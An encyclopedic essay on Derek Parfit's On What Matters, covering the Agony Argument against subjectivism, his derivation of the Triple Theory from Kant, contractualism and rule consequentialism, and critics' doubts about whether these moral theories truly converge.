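# Derek Parfit's On What Matters: the Triple Theory and the claim that moral theories converge

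## The book and its view of reasons

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* is a three-volume work of moral philosophy. The first two volumes were published in 2011 and the third in 2017. Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher who spent his career at All Souls College, Oxford, defends two major claims in it. The first is that there are objective truths about what we have reason to care about and do, which hold whatever we want. The second is that the leading theories of right and wrong, which philosophers usually treat as rivals, in their best forms agree about which acts are wrong. He calls the view that combines these theories the Triple Theory.

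### How the book grew

Parfit's first book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), made him famous for its arguments about personal identity and future generations. It said little about Kant and almost nothing about the nature of moral truth. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, traces the change of subject partly to a collection of critical essays on that book, which Dancy was editing in the 1990s. Parfit began writing replies to the contributors, and these grew until they seemed likely to fill three volumes. By then he had begun to develop his own framework from the material, so he withdrew, and the essays appeared in 1997 without his replies. Dancy also reports that Parfit had an older worry that if moral judgements only express what we care about, then nobody can be mistaken in caring or failing to care about something, and so nothing really matters.

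In November 2002 Parfit gave the Tanner Lectures at Berkeley. The published text, *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), already contains the derivation that leads from a revised Kantian principle to a form of consequentialism. A longer draft followed, titled *Climbing the Mountain* in reference to the hoped-for agreement between the theories. Sandis (2011) reports in a Times Higher Education review, *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, that drafts circulated for more than a decade, and that philosophers held conferences and published an edited volume on the book before it was published.

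*On What Matters* finally came out in May 2011 and ran to 1,440 pages. Mark Schroeder, reviewing it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thought it was four books under one title. Part 1 is a treatise on reasons and rationality. In Parts 2 and 3, Parfit reworks his Berkeley lectures and argues that the moral theories converge. Comments by the philosophers Susan Wolf, Allen Wood, Barbara Herman and T. M. Scanlon follow, with Parfit's replies. Part 6 is a treatise of about 360 pages on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

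Parfit died suddenly on 2 January 2017. Volume 3 appeared later that month, together with *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a collection of essays by his critics, edited by the philosopher Peter Singer.

Very little of *On What Matters* concerns practice. In a passage that Sandis quotes, Parfit says that what matters is that rich people give up some luxuries, stop overheating the atmosphere and keep the planet fit for intelligent life. Near the end of volume 2, he writes that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. At the end of volume 3 (Parfit, 2017), he says that the rich ought to give at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn to the world's poorest people, and that what now matters most is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival. Prospect's review of the book noted with regret that he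 had meant to say more in a fourth volume.

### Three theories that look like rivals

Under Kant's Formula of Universal Law, as Parfit states it, it is wrong to act on a maxim unless we could also rationally will that it be a universal law. A maxim is roughly the policy or aim behind an act. Kant's best example is someone who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone felt free to do that, Kant argues, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower's trick would stop working. So the borrower, who relies on other people being more honest than he is, can't will that everyone act as he does.

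Scanlonian contractualism, developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, starts from what we can justify to one another. An act is wrong when it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is reasonable rejection, not agreement, and the theory rests on the value of a relation of mutual respect. Someone who would bear a heavy burden under a proposed principle can object to it on her own behalf, and the others have to answer her.

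Consequentialism comes in two forms. Act consequentialism is the view that we ought always to do whatever act would have the best results. Rule consequentialism is the view that we ought to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. One of Parfit's cases in the lectures shows the difference. A runaway train is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to open a trapdoor on a bridge so that a sixth person, White, falls in front of it and dies. If nothing else is at stake, an act consequentialist has to open the trapdoor. A rule consequentialist first asks which rules it would be best for people to accept, and Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, expects a rule against killing the innocent to be among them.

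Aiming at the best results and following the best rules can require different acts. Parfit, drawing on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, explains that if everyone believed it right to do whatever would make things go best, things would probably not go best. People who think they may lie or kill whenever doing so would produce the best results will often misjudge the results, and others will have less reason to trust them. Things would probably go better if people held moral beliefs closer to the ordinary ones. The Triple Theory includes the rule version of consequentialism, so Parfit is not trying to reconcile Kant with the view that any act is right if it does enough good.

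Even so, the three theories look far apart. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a would-be murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and it is hard to imagine that the rules with the best results would forbid that lie. Contractualists object to how consequentialists add up benefits and burdens across people. If only the total matters, enough small benefits can justify a terrible burden on one person. Many contractualists want to give that person something like a veto. John Rawls, the most influential contractualist of the last century, wrote that it would be "a disaster" for the contract view if it led to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only people's well-being.

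### Reasons and the Agony Argument

Kant's formula and Parfit's revision of it both depend on what we could rationally will. To apply either, we need an account of which choices are rational, and Parfit develops such an account in part 1.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing, wanting or believing something. Parfit (2001) admits that this is hardly a definition, since "counts in favour of" means much the same as "gives a reason for". For example, if walnuts would kill a patient, he has a reason to avoid them, whether or not anyone has told him. If he eats one in ignorance, he isn't being irrational, because rationality depends on what we believe while reasons depend on the facts. To set ignorance aside, Parfit supposes that people know everything relevant. On that assumption, people could rationally do whatever they have sufficient reason to do, meaning that their reasons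 for doing it aren't outweighed by stronger reasons against it.

Subjectivism about reasons is the view that all reasons come from our desires or aims, either the ones we have or the ones we would have if we were well informed and thought carefully. Its most famous forerunner is David Hume, who said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. The view is common in economics, where rationality often means satisfying one's preferences efficiently. It also explains the obvious fact that someone who loves opera has a reason to buy a ticket and someone who hates it doesn't.

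Parfit explains the opera case differently, saying that the opera lover's reason comes from the enjoyment she will have. More generally, we tend to want things that are in some way worth having, so we usually have reasons to do what would fulfil our desires. This weakens the support for subjectivism but doesn't show that it is false. To show that, he relies mainly on what he calls the Agony Argument. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, working from a 2009 draft of the book, notes that Parfit calls only this one of his three arguments against subjectivism "decisive".

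Parfit asks us to imagine someone who knows that some future event will put him through a period of agony. He has all the relevant information and has deliberated as well as anyone could, but he still has no desire to avoid the agony, and avoiding it wouldn't help fulfill any of his other present desires. If subjectivism is true, he has no reason to want to avoid the agony and no reason to try, even if trying would have no downside. Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false, because this person surely does have such reasons.

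Parfit's case works only if the agony is in the future. By "agony" he means having a sensation that one intensely dislikes. Someone in that state will want it to stop, so subjectivists can easily explain the reason to end present agony. But a person can know that he will want something later without wanting it now, and subjectivism as Parfit defines it counts only present desires. Sobel agrees that the case is possible, and he sees why it is more troubling than the familiar complaint that subjectivism gives a contented villain no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that conclusion about the villain, but few would want to say that future agony gives a person reasons only if he minds it in advance.

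A subjectivist's obvious first defence is that the man is inconsistent. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit had described a person who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose a terrible operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. Michael Smith suggested that a subjectivist can criticise this person for drawing an arbitrary line, which makes his desires less coherent. Parfit replied that the line is arbitrary only because the day of the week gives him no reason to care less, while the amount of pain does give him a reason to care more, and a subjectivist can't make either claim. Chappell argues that the Tuesday man could become perfectly coherent by ceasing to care about agony on any day, which would hardly be an improvement.

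Sobel's own defence is better. He accepts that we have reason now to avoid future agony and argues that subjectivists can accept this too. They need a Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will have a reason to get something later, he has a reason now to help bring that about. The man in the example will badly want his agony to stop. That desire will give him a reason then, so by the principle he has a reason now.

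Parfit thought that subjectivists aren't entitled to such a principle. Sobel points out that the principle doesn't apply until the person starts to care about something, and that it then serves whatever he cares about, without picking out any goal as worth having. Subjectivists already accept standards that hold whether or not the agent accepts them, such as the standard that only well-informed desires count, and this principle looks like another of the same kind. If the resulting view no longer deserves the name "subjectivism", Sobel is happy to give up the name. All our reasons would still come from concerns that we have no reason to have, and the Agony Argument would not have shown that this is wrong.

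Chappell replies that Sobel has answered only half of Parfit's argument. Even if the principle gives the man a reason to act so as to avoid the agony, he still has no reason to *want* to avoid it. Sobel hints that the principle could be extended to wanting when he allows that a future desire might give someone a present reason to have a desire. But this extension runs into the original problem. On a subjectivist view, the future desire gives the man a reason simply because he will have it, so an equally strong future desire to be in agony, or to count blades of grass, would give him an equally strong reason. Most of us think that wanting to escape agony makes sense in a way that wanting to suffer it for no further purpose does not.

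That seems right, though the two sides are closer than they look. Parfit himself denies that we have any reason to dislike the sensations we dislike, so on his view too, the badness of agony depends on this dislike. He differs from the subjectivist in thinking that, given the dislike, anyone has a reason to want not to be in that state. Sobel has probably successfully defended the subjectivist's verdict about what the man should do, but he hasn't shown that the subjectivist can say the man is missing something if he doesn't care.

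The more serious gap for Parfit's larger purposes is that the Agony Argument is about a person's own agony, while the derivation to come needs reasons to care about strangers. Sobel's transfer principle can't supply them, since he says explicitly that a subjectivist can accept it and still deny that everyone has a reason to help people in distress. Parfit needs a further argument, and Chappell finds one in *Reasons and Persons*. An egoist, who thinks we have most reason to do whatever is best for ourselves, can be asked why he should care now about a pain that is years away. The natural reply is that pain matters because of how it feels, and later pain will feel just as bad. But the same is true of other people's pain, which makes it hard to hold that a stranger's pain gives us no reason at all. The argument doesn't settle how strong that reason is compared with our reasons to look after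 ourselves.

### The wide value-based view

On Parfit's wide value-based view, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving or doing, and we can weigh them from two points of view. From an impartial point of view, everyone's well-being matters equally, but from our own we have stronger reasons to care about ourselves and the people close to us. There is often no precise truth about how these impartial and personal reasons compare, so when they conflict we often have sufficient reason to act on either.

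In the Berkeley lectures, Parfit imagines that an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger, Black, in collapsing wreckage. Rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If the decision were yours, you could rationally tell them to save your leg, since losing it would be much worse for you. You could also rationally tell them to save Black, since her life matters as much as yours and death is much worse than the loss of a leg. But if Black is young and has a good life ahead of her, she doesn't have sufficient reason to die for the sake of your leg.

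Sidgwick held a similar view. He thought we always have sufficient reason to do what is best for ourselves and always have sufficient reason to do what is best for everyone, and that when these conflict we have no decisive reason to choose either. Parfit rejects the first claim because a small gain to ourselves can be too trivial to justify a great loss to others. In the lectures he keeps the second, and says that any of us would have sufficient reason to give up our life to save two strangers. This is a bold claim, because when applied to people we love, it seems to imply that a parent could rationally let her own child die so that two other children might live, and many people will doubt that. Parfit is careful not to base his derivation on so strong a claim.

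Parfit's derivation has to rest on the wide view of reasons, or something like it. The derivation asks each person to imagine having the power to choose which principles everyone will accept, and looks for principles that everyone could rationally choose. Suppose the principles concern how much the rich should give to the poor. If the only reasons were self-interested ones, a rich person would have to choose principles that let her keep her money, a poor person would have to choose principles that took some of it away, and no set of principles would be rational for both. Subjectivism has the same problem, because no single set would best fulfil everyone's informed desires. Parfit says that his formula could not succeed on either theory. If the wide view is true, the rich person can rationally choose principles that cost her a good deal because they would benefit other people, and it becomes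 possible that everyone could choose the same ones.

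## From Kant's formula to the Triple Theory

Parfit gets from Kant to the Triple Theory in four steps. He starts from the Formula of Universal Law, Kant's test of whether we could rationally will our maxim as a universal law. Parfit finds two versions of this test in Kant. In the first, we ask "What if everyone did that?" and imagine everyone acting on the maxim. In the second, we ask "What if everyone thought like you?" and imagine everyone believing such acts to be permissible. He builds on the second version, and two examples in Chappell show why. It isn't wrong to give more to charity than the average person, though we couldn't all do it, or to buy only second-hand books, though we might not like a world in which everyone did. We can still will that everyone believe these acts permissible.

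### Step 1: dropping the maxim

Kant judges an act by the agent's maxim, which may be a very broad policy. Parfit imagines an egoist whose only policy is to do whatever would be best for himself. This man couldn't rationally will that everyone live by his policy, because he would suffer from other people's egoism. Kant's formula therefore implies that he acts wrongly when he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward, or pays a debt to protect his reputation. Yet neither act is wrong, even if the rescue may earn him no moral credit.

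Kant's own maxim "Never lie" is another example. He couldn't rationally have willed that nobody ever lie, even to a would-be murderer, so his formula implies that he acted wrongly every time he told anyone the truth. Parfit calls such maxims "mixed" because acting on them is only sometimes wrong. He revises the formula so that it applies to what the person is intentionally doing instead of to their maxim. On this version, an act is wrong unless the agent could rationally will that everyone believe such acts to be permissible.

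The revised test depends on what counts as "such acts". In Chappell's example, someone who kicks a man named Bob could rationally will that everyone feel free to kick people named Bob, provided that neither the kicker nor his friends have that name. Parfit answers that we must describe the act in the morally relevant way, and the victim's name isn't morally relevant. This is reasonable, but it means we need some sense of what is morally relevant before we can apply the test, and the verdict will be vague where that sense is vague.

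### Step 2: from what I could will to what everyone could will

Parfit's main objection to Kant's formula concerns a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away black guests. He could rationally will that every hotel owner do the same, since every owner around him already does. He could also will that everyone, including the people he turns away, believe this to be right. Kant had in mind wrongdoers who make an exception of themselves, like the borrower whose false promise works only because other people keep theirs. The hotel owner makes no such exception, and he knows that even if everyone treated others as he does, nobody would treat him that way. The same is true of rich people who give nothing to the poor. The Golden Rule, which Kant dismissed with contempt, handles these cases better, because the owner wouldn't will such treatment if he were going to be one of the people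 turned away.

The High Stakes Objection, as Chappell explains it, applies even without a privileged group. Suppose you can save your own life only by murdering someone. Living among people who all thought such murders permissible would be dangerous, but it would probably still be better for you than dying now. So you could rationally will that everyone think such murders permissible, and your murder passes the test.

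Other philosophers had suggested readings of Kant that would avoid such results. Thomas Nagel has us imagine that we will be in everyone's position, and Rawls has us imagine that we don't know who we are. Scanlon asks what everyone could will. Parfit doubts that Kant meant any of these things. He finds nearly twenty statements of the Formula of Universal Law in Kant, none of which refers to what everyone could will. But he thinks Scanlon's suggestion is the best way to revise the formula. It leads to the Kantian Contractualist Formula, which says that we ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Under this formula, the hotel owner has to consider what his would-be guests could rationally will, and the murderer has to consider what his victim could.

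In this thought experiment, each person imagines choosing principles alone for everyone, now and in the future, knowing who she is and how the principles would affect her. Despite the name, nobody makes a contract. Parfit leaves out bargaining because it would favour those who would lose least without an agreement, such as the rich when the question is what they owe the poor.

Parfit also leaves out Rawls's veil of ignorance. The veil makes people impartial, but "crudely, like frontal lobotomy", because it hides conflicts of interest instead of resolving them. It also weakens the protection contractualists want to give individuals. Behind the veil, someone might gamble on a principle that ruins a few people and benefits the rest, whereas a person who knows she is one of the few can reject it.

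Parfit gives an example of how people with conflicting interests might still choose the same principle. Suppose that people can share some goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, and that the total benefit will be the same however they divide them. On the wide value-based view, everyone could rationally choose a principle of equal shares, since nobody is rationally required to hold out for more. But nobody could rationally choose a principle that gave them less than an equal share. A woman might generously give part of her own share to a stranger, but choosing a principle that gave all women smaller shares would not be generous. Any unequal division gives someone less than an equal share, so equal shares is the only principle that everyone could rationally choose.

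Awkwardly, however, the formula makes right and wrong depend on what would happen if everyone accepted a principle, and some of those effects may have nothing to do with whether the principle is true. Chappell imagines that climate change would magically stop if everyone believed it wrong to read children's stories. We would all have strong reason to will that belief, but reading the stories would still be harmless. Parfit could try to exclude such side effects and count only what happens when people follow the principle. Gideon Rosen's *Might Kantian Contractualism Be the Supreme Principle of Morality?* (2009) gives counterexamples that still work after this change. Suppose that gremlins would wreak havoc if everyone complied with any moral principle. Willing that everyone accept one would then be very risky, but some acts would surely still be wrong. We could amend the formula again to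 ask what people would will in a similar world without gremlins, but Rosen thinks this would make it too complex and ad hoc to be the supreme principle of morality.

Liam Murphy makes a less exotic version of this objection. Real legislators can judge a law by its likely effects because enforcement secures high compliance. People working out what is right have no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance, so Murphy thinks the effects of imagined acceptance are morally irrelevant.

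As Chappell notes, Parfit claims that his formula describes a higher-level wrong-making feature that all the others fall under, not the most important one. This helps a little with Rosen's cases, since a formula might usefully unify ordinary wrongs in the actual world and still fail in a world with gremlins. It doesn't answer Murphy, who doubts that facts about imagined acceptance matter even in the actual world.

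### Step 3: the argument for rule consequentialism

Optimific principles are the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit uses "best" to mean what everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. This need not be the largest total of well-being, because we might also have impartial reasons to want people to share benefits more equally. To get from the Kantian Contractualist Formula to rule consequentialism, he needs four further premises:

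1. Everyone could rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
2. Everyone has impartial reasons to choose the optimific principles.
3. Nobody has contrary reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
4. There are no significantly different principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.

If all four are true, the optimific principles are the only ones that everyone could rationally will, so they are the ones we ought to follow. The first premise is safe as long as we assume people know the relevant facts, including facts about their reasons. The second follows from what Parfit means by "best", if he is right that there are outcomes everyone has reason to want. Ridge (2009), in *Climb Every Mountain?*, objects to the idea of universal acceptance, arguing that a plausible rule consequentialism must take account of every possible level of acceptance.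 But the derivation depends most on the last two premises.

Any set of principles will be bad for somebody. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue, who knows that if everyone accepts the optimific principles, she and the people she loves will die young. He thinks she could still rationally choose these principles, because so many other people would gain. Suppose a rich person cares a million times as much about her own well-being as about any stranger's. She might refuse to give $10,000 to the world's poorest people. Now suppose she has the deciding vote on whether a hundred million rich people, herself included, should each pay $10,000. Her loss would be the same, but the poor would receive a thousand billion dollars, a hundred million times what she gives up. Even on her extremely selfish weighting, she has sufficient reason to vote yes. Choosing principles for everyone, now and in the future,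 is a similar choice with even larger numbers. On Parfit's assumptions, by choosing the optimific principles, Blue would save several million people from dying young.

This is harder to say to a parent whose child would be among those lost. Parfit first answers, again, that millions of lives are at stake, enough to outweigh any reasonable partiality. Chappell objects that this answer wouldn't work in a universe that existed only briefly. He also finds it odd that the future existence of unrelated generations should affect whether you may sacrifice your child to save five others.

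Parfit's second answer is that where people couldn't otherwise agree, we could ask what they would choose from behind a veil of ignorance. This brings back the device he criticised in Rawls. If it is rational for the parent to be partial to her child, it is hard to see why we should ask what she would choose if she didn't know which child was hers. The first answer is better, and it may be enough for the actual world.

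Even then, having reason to choose a principle for everyone differs from having reason to follow it. A parent who chooses the optimific principles in the thought experiment saves millions of people, but following one of them by letting her child die might save only five. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that we don't always have sufficient reason to act as rule consequentialism requires. If he is right, either rule consequentialism is false or we sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what morality requires. This makes the conclusion less appealing, though it doesn't challenge the third premise, which is only about choosing principles.

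For the fourth premise, Parfit argues that if everyone accepted principles that made things go much worse, some people would lose heavily. Those people would have impartial reasons and strong personal reasons not to choose these principles, so they couldn't rationally choose them. He allows that everyone might be able to rationally choose principles only slightly worse than the optimific ones, and adjusts his conclusion to include them.

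Chappell notes that the third and fourth premises are in tension. The more choices we count as rational, the easier it is to believe that Blue and the parent could rationally choose the optimific principles, but the harder it is to exclude other principles. For example, everyone might be able to rationally choose a ban on harming people as a means. Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian Argument for Consequentialism*, denies Parfit's claim that people choosing principles would lack decisive reasons to choose ones that support prohibitions on harming. Another possibility may be worse for Parfit. Perhaps we all have impartial reason to want nobody to be harmed as a means, whatever else is at stake. Keeping to the ban would then count as "best" in Parfit's sense. His argument would succeed, but its conclusion would be consequentialist in name only.

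### The Deontic Beliefs Restriction

Parfit can reply that such objections rely on the belief that harming people as a means is wrong. His Deontic Beliefs Restriction says that when we apply a contractualist formula, we may not appeal to our beliefs about which acts are wrong. The formula is supposed to tell us which acts are wrong, so it would be circular to use those beliefs to decide which principles people could choose. We can appeal to these beliefs later, when we decide whether to accept the formula.

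To see what difference this makes, suppose we can save one person's life only by destroying another person's leg. The Harmful Means Principle forbids inflicting such an injury on someone as a means of benefiting other people. The Greater Burden Principle permits imposing a burden on someone if that is the only way to save someone else from a much greater burden. Chappell reports that Parfit grants that many people find the first principle very intuitive. But if we can't say that destroying the leg would be wrong, we have to compare what each person stands to lose. Losing a life is much worse than losing a leg, so the person who would otherwise die has the stronger objection. If the earthquake case in Parfit's lectures is a guide, the other person could rationally accept losing the leg.

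Otsuka thinks that this restriction rules out less than Parfit supposes. Using someone's body as a means might itself be a reason against the act, apart from whether the act is wrong. Parfit replies that when people consider such cases, they first judge that the act is wrong and don't start from some other reason against saving the most lives. Otsuka answers that our moral intuitions may draw our attention to that other reason. He seems right. Even if we notice a reason only because an act strikes us as wrong, it doesn't follow that the reason consists in the act's wrongness.

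Parfit does better when he asks how strong this other reason could be. If we set wrongness aside, we are left only with a fact about which events cause which others, and it is hard to believe that this fact could matter more than somebody's life. Chappell finds this persuasive but admits that it is "more of a table-thump than an argument". Anyone who thinks that using a person's body matters greatly in itself can keep that view without breaking Parfit's rule, so the fourth premise remains in doubt.

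### Step 4: bringing in Scanlon

In Scanlon's original test of reasonable rejection, we must compare people's objections one at a time, and each objection must concern how the principle would affect the person making it. Parfit wants to revise both requirements.

In *Responses*, a late reply to his critics, Parfit imagines a principle that tells doctors to give one person twenty more years of life instead of giving five more years to each of a thousand people. The one person has a stronger claim than any one of the thousand, who would lose only five years. But the thousand would together lose 5,000 years, which is 250 times as much as the one person would lose. Parfit thinks they could reasonably reject the principle for this reason, and that Scanlon should therefore let the number of people affected count.

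The other revision concerns outcomes that are worse but not worse for anyone. Suppose we choose an energy policy that greatly lowers the quality of life in future centuries. The people who live then can't complain that our policy made them worse off, because if we had chosen differently, other people would have been born instead. Still, things go much worse. Parfit suggests that in special cases like this one, Scanlon should let people reject a principle because its acceptance would make things go worse from an impartial point of view. In other cases, Scanlon could keep his claim that objections must appeal to burdens on particular people.

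With these changes, Scanlon's theory can be combined with the other two. If Parfit's third step works, every significantly different alternative to the optimific principles is one that somebody couldn't rationally choose, and that person has a very strong objection to it. Nobody has as strong an objection to the optimific principles, because everyone could rationally choose them. It therefore seems unreasonable for anyone to reject them.

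Scanlon has since partly changed his view. In a colloquium paper, *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he says it was a mistake to compare objections only in pairs. He used to think the problem was that ignoring the numbers conflicts with common sense about rescue cases. He now thinks it also conflicts with contractualism itself, because it fails to take everyone's reasons into account.

His new account starts with a rescuer who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. If one stranger is on the first rock and several are on the second, the single person can't reasonably reject a principle on which the rescuer saves the others. Her reason to want to live balances that of one person on the second rock, but nothing balances the reasons of the rest.

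Scanlon then asks whether one member of a group of four could reasonably reject a principle that let the rescuer save three other people instead. She can't add her companions' reasons to her own, because she doesn't personally have them, so they don't make her claim any stronger. But if she rejects the principle, her companions will live too, and this counterbalances what the three would lose. So she can reasonably reject it.

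This works well when everyone stands to lose the same thing. To apply it to Parfit's doctors, Scanlon would need to say how many losses of five years balance one loss of twenty. If the other 999 losses together are enough, any one of the thousand could reject the principle, as Parfit wants. But Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of such comparisons, and he doesn't think every small benefit should count. In his best-known example, a technician is in great pain at a television station, and we can help him only by interrupting a match that many people are watching. Scanlon says that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant here. He admits that whether a reason is relevant is broadly a moral question.

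Scanlon also resists Parfit's charge that his theory demands too much. He had written that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you when every alternative would burden others much more. Parfit took this to mean that one man, Grey, would have to give an organ to another, White, if this would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Scanlon replies that we have to consider what living under such a principle would be like. White couldn't count on keeping the organ, because someone who would benefit more might claim it. This reply brings Scanlon closer to rule consequentialists, who also look at the general effects of accepting a principle. But he still begins with each person's reasons for wanting security, whereas they begin with how well things go overall.

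Scanlon hasn't accepted Parfit's other revision. He still thinks that only an individual's personal reasons can be grounds for rejecting a principle. That seems to leave the energy case unsolved, since nobody in the future is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### The formula

According to the Triple Theory, an act is wrong just when some principle disallows such acts and is "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable". Parfit says that we have strong reasons to accept this theory, but he doesn't claim that we ought to. He thinks we could justifiably reject it if its implications conflicted too often with our intuitions.

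We rely mainly on the first condition to identify wrong acts, by working out which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. The second condition requires that each person could rationally choose the principle, knowing what burdens it would impose on her. The word "uniquely" is needed because if everyone could also choose a seriously conflicting principle, we couldn't use the Kantian test to decide which to follow. Parfit regards the second condition as more fundamental than the first, and it also gives him a reason for following the best rules that doesn't assume that only how well things go ultimately matters.

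The third condition adds that the principle must survive each person's objections. Optimific principles should always do so on Parfit's revised version of Scanlon's test, but they might not on Scanlon's own version. For example, an optimific principle could require people alive now to make sacrifices for a better energy policy. They would have a personal objection to this principle, while no future person would have a personal objection to a principle that didn't require the sacrifices. People alive now could then reasonably reject a principle that both the Kantian and the rule consequentialist accept.

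## What the agreement would show

### The argument from disagreement

Parfit wants the three theories to agree because he thinks some kinds of disagreement threaten the idea of moral truth. Most kinds don't, including the common ones in which people lack some of the facts, have a stake in the answer or mean different things by the same words. But many Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists have thought about morality as carefully as anyone and know one another's arguments, and they still reach conflicting conclusions. Parfit calls such people our epistemic peers. If we have no reason to think our beliefs more likely to be true than theirs, he says, we couldn't rationally keep our own. Marius Baumann notes in *In Search of the Trinity* (2021) that this is an especially strong view, since we might instead just become less confident.

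Parfit had long been hopeful about agreement. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, so it wasn't irrational to have high hopes for it. In a later passage, quoted in Michael Rosen's *Non-Religious Ethics?* (2013), Parfit replies to Susan Wolf in volume 2 that it wouldn't matter greatly if morality contained several true principles with no higher principle to unify them. But if we can't resolve our disagreements, he says, we have reason to doubt that there are any true principles, and "morality might be an illusion".

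Deep disagreement among careful thinkers is evidence against moral truth, and the convergence claim partly answers this worry. If Parfit is right, Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists don't disagree deeply, though they seem to, so there is less evidence against moral truth than there seemed to be. This would remove one of the main reasons for doubt, but it wouldn't prove that any moral claim is true.

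Near the end of volume 1, Parfit writes, "These people are climbing the same mountain on different sides." They start far apart because the familiar versions of their theories conflict. As they improve their theories they get closer, and at the top they find that they accept the same principles. The image also suggests that they climbed separately, which matters if their agreement is to count as evidence. Three surveyors who measure a mountain independently and get the same height are probably right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if one of them corrected the others' figures to match his own.

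### Are these still the original theories?

In *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, McNaughton and Rawling (2014) think that Parfit has corrected the theories a lot. They say the theories' agreement is unsurprising if he modified them to agree, and that it becomes weaker evidence the further he moves from the usual versions.

McNaughton and Rawling's main example is Kant's view of reasons. On their reading, Kant's test determines what counts as a reason. The fact that a lying promise would make me money is no reason to make one, because I couldn't will that everyone act on that policy. Parfit instead starts with reasons that don't depend on any test, and uses them to work out what people could rationally will. They say that he thereby gives up "the central plank of Kantianism". Even if his version agrees with rule consequentialism, we have no evidence that a genuinely Kantian theory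 would. Scanlon, who also starts from reasons, makes the same point about Kant in his commentary.

Michael Rosen doubts that Kant was a contractualist. Parfit relies on Kant's statement, in the standard translation, that the victim of a lying promise can't possibly "agree to" it. The German verb is *einstimmen*, which Rosen says Kant uses for judgements that coincide, the way two watches agree. German has a different verb for consenting, *zustimmen*, which Kant never uses in his moral writings.

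Wolf's objection concerns autonomy, a person's authority over her own life. Kantians think it matters whether people actually consent to what we do to them, but Parfit's formula is about what they could rationally choose. In his earthquake case, you could rationally give up your leg to save Black's life, but that hardly entitles the rescuers to take it if you refuse. A review in The New York Review of Books gives a similar example, in which someone destroys one of your legs to save a stranger's life but wouldn't destroy the other to save his computer. On Parfit's reading of Kant, he isn't treating you merely as a means, because he gives your interests some weight. The reviewer thinks this leaves out the Kantian idea that people have rights that protect them even when harming them would do more good overall.

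Parfit replies that he never ignored actual consent. He says many acts are wrong because the person affected doesn't consent, even if she could rationally have done so. To cover these acts, he suggests a Rights Principle, under which everyone has a right not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

This may give Wolf the verdicts she wants, but a Kantian will ask what the right depends on. Under the Triple Theory, you have a right not to have your leg taken only if an optimific principle, one whose acceptance by everyone would make things go best, disallows taking it. McNaughton and Rawling imagine a society so bloodthirsty that teaching people not to kill the innocent would be extremely burdensome. The best rules for that society might not include a ban on such killing, whereas Kant thought such bans hold wherever there are moral agents. When they later pressed Parfit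 on this, he answered that he wasn't defending any ultimate moral view, only a claim about how Kant's formula and rule consequentialism are related. He could therefore leave open which bans the two would support. That is consistent, but Kantians who care about these bans have good reason to wait until they know which ones would be supported before agreeing that their theory converges with rule consequentialism.

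Allen Wood and Barbara Herman have doubts about Parfit's method. Wood calls cases like the runaway train "worse than useless for moral philosophy". He thinks they leave out people's rights and entitlements and encourage us to see value in states of affairs, when for Kant it lies in persons. Parfit replies that philosophers such as Philippa Foot and Judith Thomson mostly used these cases to argue against consequentialism. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but not to the complaint about missing information. Parfit also notes that Wood wants him to consider general principles instead of particular cases, while Wolf wants the reverse, and he thinks we should consider both. Herman's "A Mismatch of Methods" describes the Triple Theory as an "avowedly hybrid theory" that ends up strongly consequentialist in character, which suggests that the Kantian side has changed more to reach agreement.

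Parfit's general reply to such complaints is that he has kept what is valuable in Kant. He drops Kant's appeal to maxims to save the Formula of Universal Law, which many Kantians had regretfully given up on. In volume 1 he accepts that the result is no longer Kant's own view, but says this is no objection because he is developing a Kantian theory that may make progress. If the aim is to find a better theory, he is right. But the argument from disagreement depends on what actual Kantians believe, or at least would believe after careful thought, and those who think autonomy is part of what is valuable in Kant still disagree with him.

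Parfit could also reply that his critics attack a bolder claim than he made, since he never said that we ought to accept the Triple Theory. T. Chappell (2012, *Climbing Which Mountain?*), not the Chappell of the earlier sections, reports that Parfit corrected a draft on this point, and concludes that he was offering the theory for discussion. Mark Schroeder suggested that Parfit wanted to show by example that moral progress is possible. This more modest aim survives many of the objections. But a theory offered only for discussion doesn't yet give us the agreement that would weaken the case against moral truth.

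The theories might also agree because philosophers share many intuitions and each keeps whichever version of a theory fits those intuitions best. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, notes that Parfit tests theories partly by their fit with our intuitions about particular kinds of act. Hooker thinks Parfit should have gone further and included common-sense morality, with its general duty to do good, its bans on harming and lying, its special duties to family and friends, and its permission to favour oneself to some extent. That would make a Quadruple Theory, and adding a suitable form of virtue ethics might make it a Quintuple one. Hooker means this as a friendly extension, but the easier it is for a theory to join the agreement, the weaker the agreement is as evidence that the shared intuitions are true.

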